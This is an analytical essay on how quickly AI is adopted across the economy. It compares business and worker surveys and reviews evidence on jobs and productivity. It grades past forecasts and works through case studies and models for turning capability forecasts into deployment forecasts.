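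Judging by the Census data, weighting explains less than a quarter of the gap. Weighting that survey by employment raises the rate by 14 points, from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points to explain. Some of the remainder may come from who answers. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know. They may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. In addition, businesses may think the Census question covers only substantial use, which is what the bureau originally designed it to measure.

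The worker survey and the Census survey are also hard to reconcile. According to Bonney and colleagues' paper, firms with 41% of employment have at least some workers who use AI in their tasks. The worker survey found that 41% of all workers use it. Both figures can be right only if nearly everybody at those firms uses AI, which is unlikely even allowing for differences in whom the surveys cover. Either firms don't know about some of their employees' AI use, or workers overstate it.

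Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and the worker survey for the share of workers who do. He treats the 78% figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. One of these measures had passed 60% in 2025 and another was still below 25% in October 2026, so a forecaster who predicts that "60% of companies" will use AI by some date needs to name the survey.

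### How much work they do with it

Most people who use AI use it for only a small part of their work. In the worker survey, 35% had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives may not be typical of their staff.

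Firms that use AI also tend to use it for only a few purposes. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions. The most common function is sales and marketing, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Production and distribution are among the least common. Workers who use generative AI use it mainly for writing and editing.

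Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American firms for *AI, productivity, and work*. Most firms were renting AI tools rather than building their own systems. Subscriptions, outside services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with at least 500 employees.

AI agents were rarer still. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function, but in nearly every function, fewer than 10% had begun to use agents at scale. The highest rate was 24%, for software engineering at technology companies. Even in information technology and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two thirds or more reported not using them. Models have improved a great deal since that survey, so agent use is probably higher in late 2026.

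Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms using AI use it only to help workers with their tasks. Among firms that have used it to replace tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. Anthropic's Economic Index makes a similar distinction in its data on Claude use, counting a task as *automation* if the user delegates it completely and as *augmentation* if the user works on it with the AI.

### Effects on jobs

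The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the second round, which ended in February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the firms reporting no change did not use AI. If every firm that reported a change was among the 18% using AI, about one in nine AI-using firms had cut jobs and one in eight had added them. The survey also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. This matters because large firms expect AI to reduce their workforce, while many small ones expect modest growth. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that AI will reduce net employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

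Job cuts may become more common as firms use AI for more of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more business functions are more likely to report job cuts. It finds no such link for the number of tasks in which workers use AI, after accounting for the firm's wider AI use and investment. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the number of people with access to a chatbot is a poor predictor of job losses.

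The clearest signs of disruption are among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the payroll records of 25,000 American firms and compares occupations by their exposure to AI. The table shows annual employment growth from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to April 2026.

| | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |
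| Workers of all ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |

Over the whole period, these rates imply that employment of young workers fell by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed ones. This decline has little effect on total employment because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and workers in the most exposed occupations made up 38%. If young people are as likely as anyone else to work in those occupations, the affected group is about 3% of the workforce, and a 12% fall in its employment lowers total employment by about a third of 1%.

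AI's role in the decline is still disputed. The Stanford group combined its payroll records with the Anthropic Economic Index and found that young workers did worse in occupations where more of the AI use was automation, while augmentation showed no clear relationship with employment. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff. The group also cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

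Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, according to the Stanford group's summary of their 2026 paper. But the changes at each firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, firms that encouraged its use should have reduced junior employment more. Other researchers find that part of the American decline may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

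Working from home is another possible cause. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the share of junior staff among new hires has fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that these jobs' suitability for remote work can explain the fall. Many office jobs suit both AI and remote work. Emanuel and colleagues' study of software engineers found that inexperienced staff received less advice once everyone worked from home, so employers with remote teams may have less reason to hire beginners. However, the original Stanford study found that the decline remained after adjusting for remote work. Because the two results conflict, attributing the whole decline to AI would be premature.

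### Effects on productivity and output

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres creates demand for construction and equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve economic model to estimate that the building boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the spending goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%. These estimates leave out any productivity gains. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

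In July, Furman said that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US labour productivity since 2019, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI would account for less than a twentieth of the growth. Furman also guessed that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most had not yet used it much.

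Other economists disagree about whether AI's gains are visible in the productivity data yet. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says that total factor productivity has fallen in 2026. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas took a large upward revision of the official data as a sign that AI's gains were starting to appear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, although they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

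AI can greatly speed up particular tasks and still have only a small effect on national output. Studies that Stanford HAI reviews found improvements of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Todd cites a figure of 5.7% for the share of all work that AI assisted with at the end of 2025. If AI makes that work 15% to 26% faster, total output rises by 0.75% to 1.2%, according to the fixed-proportions formula used for the surveyors. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, this is at most 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to detect in national statistics. The small share of work that AI assists with is therefore enough to explain the small national effect.

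Executives report gains of a similar size. Baslandze and colleagues asked them how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate the change in revenue per worker. The gain was about 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' expectations implied 1.8% for 2026. The executives claimed larger gains when asked about productivity directly. They may have noticed improvements that had not yet raised revenue, as the productivity J-curve would predict, or they may have been too optimistic.

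Expectations also vary between surveys. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than the finance executives expected for 2026 alone. Nine in ten of Yotzov's respondents reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Some of AI's benefits don't appear in any of these figures, because people use it for free or for much less than it is worth to them. Stanford HAI describes a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $125 per user in early 2026, which implies an annual total of $172 billion, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Their answers may differ from what they would do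 if they had to give up the tools.

### Which forecasts ran high and which ran low

Forecasters overestimated the adoption of telecommuting, but so far they have more often underestimated that of AI. Revenue is the clearest example. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026. Todd adds that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

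Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it can grow quickly with few new customers. Stanford HAI put the two companies' combined annual revenue at $44 billion in early 2026, more than double the figure from about half a year earlier. The share of American businesses using AI rose by only about two fifths in the eleven months to October. Consumers and foreign customers also contribute to revenue, but existing users probably spent much more too. A revenue forecast can therefore be too low even if a forecast of how many firms will use AI is right.

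A company can also miss its own targets in a year when the industry beats expectations. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

The Census survey is a more direct test because it asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% did, and Allen reports that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. In April 2026, Bonney and colleagues reported that 22% of businesses expected to be using AI by the autumn, and the rate in early October was 24.6%. These forecasts cover only a few months and each firm's own plans, but they show no sign that firms routinely expect to adopt AI sooner than they do.

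In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", as Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) records. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, AI scored 72.6% at the end of 2025, above forecasters' median prediction of 60%, according to Epoch AI. But firms were still using agents at scale in very few functions that year, so Altman was too early about their effect on companies even though AI had improved more than forecasters expected.

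Expected job losses have also been larger than actual ones. A third of the organisations in the McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and in nearly every business function, the reductions they expected were larger than those they had already seen. Most forecasters on Todd's panel were more cautious, and they have been right so far.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
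|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Work tasks that AI assists with, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| US businesses using AI, autumn 2026 | 22% | 24.6% | Slightly too low |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | Too low |
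| Agents changing companies' output | During 2025 | Few firms using them at scale in 2025 | Too early |
| GDP and employment, late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect | About right |

Scorecards of AI forecasts can reach opposite conclusions because they cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of the five predictions it had settled by August had failed, including Altman's on agents and Hinton's on radiologists. It deliberately selects the loudest public predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and it counts predictions that come true after their deadline as failures. Todd considers AI company leaders only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. A forecast that came true a few months late could therefore be accurately described as a failure by the Ledger's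 standard and a near miss by Todd's.

Todd's evidence on revenue and work tasks covers less than two years, which is too short to show where adoption will level off. By 1997, telecommuting had grown enough to make the US government's forecast look far too low, but growth stalled soon afterward.

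## Whether AI can shorten its own adoption lag

AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting itself to a firm's old software or teaching staff to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If that kind of work caused most of the delay with earlier technologies, AI could spread much faster than they did. But if the delay came mainly from people's decisions, or from trials that take a fixed time, better AI would shorten it much less.

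### Which delays better AI could remove

Equipment does little to delay chatbot adoption, since most users already own a suitable device. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, although adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Physical construction takes longer. AI needs data centres and power, and in farming or transport it also needs new machines. Better AI can help design all of these, but people still do most of the building.

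Connecting AI to old systems should be one of the easiest steps to speed up, because much of it is programming. An agent can read undocumented code and write the code to connect it to the AI. It won't find what employees know but have never written down. It could ask them, but they need time to answer, and some may not want to help automate their own jobs.

Training users may also get easier, since they can ask an AI system in plain language how to use it. But frequent updates give them more to relearn. Users complained when ChatGPT lost the "personality" they had liked in GPT-4, and Narayanan called such changes "a whole new switching cost", according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

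AI could plan how to redesign a department in an afternoon, but managers would still have to approve the plan and staff would have to try it out. The think tank Brookings (2026) notes that many small American firms call AI "not applicable" to their business. A better model might find a use they had missed, but only if somebody at the firm asked it.

More accurate AI needs less checking, but users can't know it is more accurate until they have checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the software company Epic. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly repeating doctors' conclusions. Better AI might have found this flaw in the data sooner, but only use on real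 patients could show how well a corrected version worked.

AI can draft an application to a regulator, but it can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so somebody else has to accept the liability. The law also has to allow the use. Brookings suggests that shared standards could speed up adoption, because buyers would not have to investigate every product themselves, but says there is little evidence for this so far.

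How much AI can shorten its own adoption lag depends on how much of the delay comes from steps it can speed up. A hypothetical insurer that wants AI to settle claims might need four years if it completes the steps one at a time.

| Step | Months today | Months with better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connect AI to the claims system | 14 | 1.4 |
| Redesign jobs and train staff | 10 | 5 |
| Persuade managers | 4 | 4 |
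| Try it on real claims | 8 | 8 |
| Get the regulator's approval | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 48 | 30.4 |

Better AI makes the first step ten times faster and halves the second, but the total time falls by only a little over a third. Even if those two steps took no time, the insurer would still need two years. It could save more by overlapping some steps, but the trial is hard to shorten because some claims take months to settle.

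### The case for short lags

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that good enough AI would avoid most of this work. He lists three things that chatbots lacked at the time: knowledge of the company they worked for, the ability to work on a project for weeks, and the ability to use a computer as a person does. He expected agents with all three, which he called drop-in remote workers, by about the end of 2027.

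He also predicted a "sonic boom" in AI's economic value. Fitting earlier models into a company takes a lot of tedious work, and the remote-worker agent might arrive before companies have finished it. Because that agent would need much less fitting, AI's economic value could then jump.

This prospect can even justify adopting AI later. Suppose redesigning work around today's models costs a firm $3 million and saves it $1 million a year until a new agent makes the redesign worthless. The firm loses $1 million on the redesign if the agent arrives in two years, but gains $3 million if it arrives in six.

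New firms could also shorten the lag. A new insurer built around AI would have no old system to connect, no staff to retrain and no reluctant managers, so it would need only the 20 months for the trial and the regulator's approval. Established insurers would then have to catch up or lose customers. But even if a newcomer with 1% of the market doubled its share every year, it would need almost six years to reach half.

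Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better models will make this work unnecessary. As evidence, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on recommendations for pesticide use. Aschenbrenner could reply that these customers are using the intermediate models he expected to need such help.

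An agent that works like a remote employee could also easily enter only the parts of the economy where work can be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely at home. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or social choices could slow AI's use in medicine and law.

### The case for long lags

*AI as Normal Technology* draws its strongest evidence for long lags from decisions with serious consequences for people. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, even though newer ones exist. A major reason is safety, because people can more easily foresee how a simple model will fail.

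Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause harm. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed nobody. Developers of driverless cars improved their systems through experience too, but they could extend road tests only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries, and sometimes each organisation, to need their own version of this process because much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten or private.

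Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made it fast. In law, faster drafting may simply lead both sides to produce more documents. They therefore do not expect even self-improving AI to overcome these limits.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to arguments based on today's adoption figures, but it does not answer the argument about serious mistakes.

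Institutions can also change faster when they are under pressure. In 2020, companies that had resisted remote work for decades adopted it within weeks because they would otherwise have had to stop work. Competition from firms built around AI might put similar pressure on companies, though less suddenly. Courts and child protection agencies face little competition, so their reliance on old methods is weak evidence about how quickly a bank or a retailer would change.

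### Software as a fast case

Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents several common kinds of memory error. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

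Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it would compile, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Much of the remaining time went on fixing errors until the program passed its tests. Sumner monitored the work on most days and changed Claude's instructions when something went wrong.

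Sumner needed an easy way to check the new code. Bun's tests did not depend on the program's language, so he could use the existing ones, which made more than a million checks on each type of computer. Even so, 19 known faults got through, which his team later fixed. Most programming can't be checked this way, because there is no finished version to compare the new one with.

Sumner added the new code to Bun's main version on 14 May. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began using it in a version released on 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to Willison (2026). The translation took 11 days, and this large-scale use began 34 days later. If a version written by hand had needed the same 34 days, AI made the translation about 33 times faster but the whole process only about nine times faster.

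GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used its Copilot agent to rewrite the software that runs Copilot. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, close to the 780,000 or so in the new Bun, but took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's. One likely reason is that GitHub replaced the code in stages and kept releasing updates, as InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but the process also included human review.

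In both cases, the people adopting AI worked for a company that sells it. They understood the tool, needed little persuasion and could change their own code without asking a regulator. Sumner worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a Claude model that was not yet on sale. Anthropic had the same advantages when, according to its October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. These cases show how short the lag can be under the best conditions, and for most firms it will probably be longer.

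Progress was more gradual for the team that maintains a critical part of .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* reports that the team kept its usual standards and merged 535 of the 878 changes its agent proposed. In a randomised trial that Brookings cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The Bun rewrite came little more than a year after those tools. Better models have probably shortened the lag in software considerably, although translating a well-tested program is an unusually favourable task for AI.

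### Driverless cars as a slow case

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were far too optimistic. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, which is enough to give every American one ride in about 13 years.

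Much of this delay came from limited capability rather than slow adoption. The cars of 2012 could not safely drive themselves around a city, so better AI would have let the service start sooner. The adoption lag is only about six years so far, counting from the opening in Phoenix.

Proving that the cars are safe also takes time. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better than this. Simulations can help find faults, but engineers must check the simulations against real roads. By contrast, a programmer can rerun Bun's million checks after every change.

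Failures can also be hard to explain. Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his partly automated Tesla hit a truck. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that investigators could tell the car had not detected the truck but not why. It is hard to be sure a correction will work when the cause of the failure is unknown.

On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways despite their good average safety record, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no collisions or injuries.

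Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, though rides on city streets continued. It was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Shared software speeds up both progress and setbacks. Waymo can correct a fault in every car at once, but a fault in one car may also be present in all the others, so a regulator has reason to restrict the whole fleet.

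### What predicts a short or a long lag

The two cases differ in nearly every way that affects the lag.

| | Translating a program | Driving a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to find mistakes | Minutes or hours, for most | Up to hundreds of millions of miles |
| Cost of a mistake while learning | Discarded code | Injury or death |
| Who has to agree | The program's owner | The company, passengers and regulators |
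| What expansion requires | More computing | More cars, depots and local testing |
| Who adopts it | People who build AI | The general public |

Because all these features favor the same outcome in each case, the comparison can't show which of them matters most. Tasks with a mixture of features are more informative. An AI system can draft a contract in seconds, but a badly worded clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. A warehouse robot needs expensive equipment, but one company owns the building, can keep people out of the robot's way and will notice a dropped box at once. A forecast based only on whether a task is digital or physical would have AI working unattended on contracts first. If fast feedback and a single decision-maker matter more, AI will work unattended in warehouses first, while lawyers still check the contracts it drafts.

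## Turning a capability forecast into a deployment forecast

Some published forecasts derive AI's economic effect from its capability by multiplying a few estimates. Others simulate the whole economy or rely on expert judgement.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP, for example, productivity rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu multiplied three estimates: AI could affect about 20% of tasks, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and automating them would cut their cost by about 14.4%.

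0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers only computer vision tasks, such as checking products for defects. The paper compares the cost of building and running a vision system with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Across all US businesses, the tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

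That figure is a poor fit for Acemoglu's purpose because it reflects costs at the time of the study, not ten years later, and assumes that each firm builds its own system. If a single system could serve the whole economy, the share would be 88%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, also accounts for firms automating part of a task. Its estimate of the profitable share is 10.8% if each firm builds its own system and 96.7% if the firms in an industry group share one. How suppliers deliver AI can change this input ninefold, even if AI's capabilities stay the same.

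Most firms now rent their AI tools, so the figures for shared systems are probably closer to the truth for chatbots and agents. With a profitable share of 80%, Acemoglu's calculation gives a gain of about 2.3%. But a profitable use can take years to spread. Svanberg and colleagues point out that suppliers have to win over many separate firms, some of which won't share the data needed to train a common system. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same group expect automation to slow once firms have automated the tasks that are already worth automating.

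Newer AI has made the other two inputs out of date as well. The 20% reflects what researchers thought models of GPT-4's generation could do, and the cost saving comes from studies of early chatbots. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, but by Todd's figure it was already assisting with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because AI can assist with a task without making it much cheaper. Using the 80% and doubling both the exposed share and the cost saving would raise the ten-year gain to about 9%. For changes that large, Hulten's theorem is only an approximation, and the bottleneck formula is a better guide.

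Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to newer data and estimates productivity gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Newer data doesn't address the objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. For example, adding up cost savings on existing tasks misses the effect of faster research.

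### A model with feedback

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that invests part of the extra output from automation in more AI. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which together determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much of each task it can carry out. Users can change settings such as how much computing power full automation requires, how fast the chip supply can grow, and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

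The model leaves out reluctant managers and lengthy trials. A single imaginary planner decides how much to invest, and adoption is limited mainly by how quickly the economy can build computing power and other capital. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model also omits regulation, data shortages and competition between AI companies. Omitting regulation and data shortages probably makes automation in the model too fast, but the model ignores AI's effect on research outside AI, which may make its growth forecasts too low. It is more useful for finding which assumptions produce rapid growth than for predicting when a particular industry will deploy AI.

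### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast capability and its effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
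- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. According to the instructions, the scenarios described capability, and regulation or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth.

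| | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects that even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, economic growth will be no faster than it was in the United States after the Second World War. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the economists' main reasons, which include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. However, their 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is wide, from 1% to 7%.

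Economists also forecast AI use, with a median of 10.1% of work hours in 2030, or 24.2% if progress is rapid. If AI made those hours 26% more productive, as early tools did in one study of software development, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth, which is close to what the economists expect. But if AI made people three times as fast, the same hours of use would add about 3.5 points a year. The economists therefore seem to expect fairly small gains per hour of use, even from AI that can outperform the user.

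Karger and colleagues also found that, when forecasting GDP growth in 2025–2029, economists disagree more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will be. Disagreement about the economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about capability for only 0.3%. About 84% reflects each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite from a review of published forecasts, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

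Both may be right about the people they studied. Cunningham included AI company leaders, whose expectations were much more extreme than those of anyone in a typical economics department. The survey's scenarios were broad, so two economists who imagined rapid progress may have pictured different AI systems, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. The survey website also prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards those rates.

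### A worked forecast for one occupation

A forecast for a single occupation makes each assumption easier to check. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much AI will raise the output of insurance claims handlers by 2035. All the inputs here are illustrative.

1. **Capability date.** AI that can settle ordinary claims as reliably as an experienced handler has a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2029 and 25% in 2032. There is a 10% chance that it won't arrive by 2035. The middle case uses 2029.
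2. **Share of tasks.** This AI could do 60% of a handler's work.
3. **Share profitable.** Using it would pay for 75% of that work.
4. **Share permitted.** The rules allow it for 80% of the profitable work.
5. **Adoption path.** Adoption follows the diffusion curve, with a ceiling of 90% of the industry. It reaches a tenth of the ceiling two years after the capability arrives, and nine tenths ten years after that. In the middle case, 35% of the industry has adopted by 2035.
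6. **Depth of use.** Insurers that adopt AI give it half of the work that is both profitable and permitted.
7. **Effect on output.** AI makes that work three times as fast, including the time people spend checking it.

At insurers that adopt, AI speeds up 18% of the work (0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50). Their output per handler rises by 13.6% under the bottleneck formula. These insurers make up 35% of the industry, so the industry-wide average gain is 4.8%. AI is involved in about 6% of all claims work, a tenth of the exposure figure. Cheaper handling doesn't cause more accidents, so the result may be about 4% fewer hours of work instead of more output.

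The last two columns show the gain in 2035 if the forecaster changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Gain with low value | Gain with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2032 | 2029 | 2027 | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Share of tasks | 50% | 60% | 70% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Share profitable | 60% | 75% | 90% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Share permitted | 60% | 80% | 95% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
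| Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Depth of use | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| Speed on AI-assisted work | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| All inputs together | | | | 0.3% | 50% |

With these ranges, the capability date and depth of use affect the forecast most, by about the same amount. Exposure, the figure forecasters quote most often, affects it least. Averaging over all possible capability dates gives 4.2%, a little below the middle case, mainly because the AI may not arrive in time.

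The date the capability arrives matters less in a longer forecast. By 2045, the gain is 11.5% if the capability arrived in 2032 and 12.2% if it arrived in 2027, because nearly every insurer that will ever adopt it has done so by then in either case. The 2045 gain still ranges from 6.9% to 21% depending on depth of use. Studying AI progress closely therefore helps more with plans for the next few years than with plans for the 2040s, which depend more on how firms will use AI.

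The lowest and highest cases, 0.3% and 50%, are far apart because each assumes that all seven inputs are off in the same direction. If each input independently had a one in four chance of taking its low value, the chance of all seven being low would be about 1 in 16,000. The extremes are much more likely if the inputs have a common cause.

### How a lag changes the forecast

If AI arrives three years early, deployment may move up by three years, by more, or not at all. The table uses the hypothetical insurer that needed four years to adopt AI, or about two and a half if the AI was good enough to help the insurer adopt it.

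| What sets the deployment date | Capability in 2030 | Capability in 2027 | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed lag of four years | 2034 | 2031 | 3 |
| A lag that better AI cuts to two and a half years | 2034 | Mid-2029 | 4.5 |
| A law that takes effect in 2034 | 2034 | 2034 | 0 |

A deployment forecast should allow for a lag when adoption depends on steps that better AI can't speed up, such as the insurer's trial. In those cases, a more capable model is a reason to move the capability date but not to assume a shorter lag. There is much less reason to allow for a lag in uses such as programming, where results are usually quick to check.

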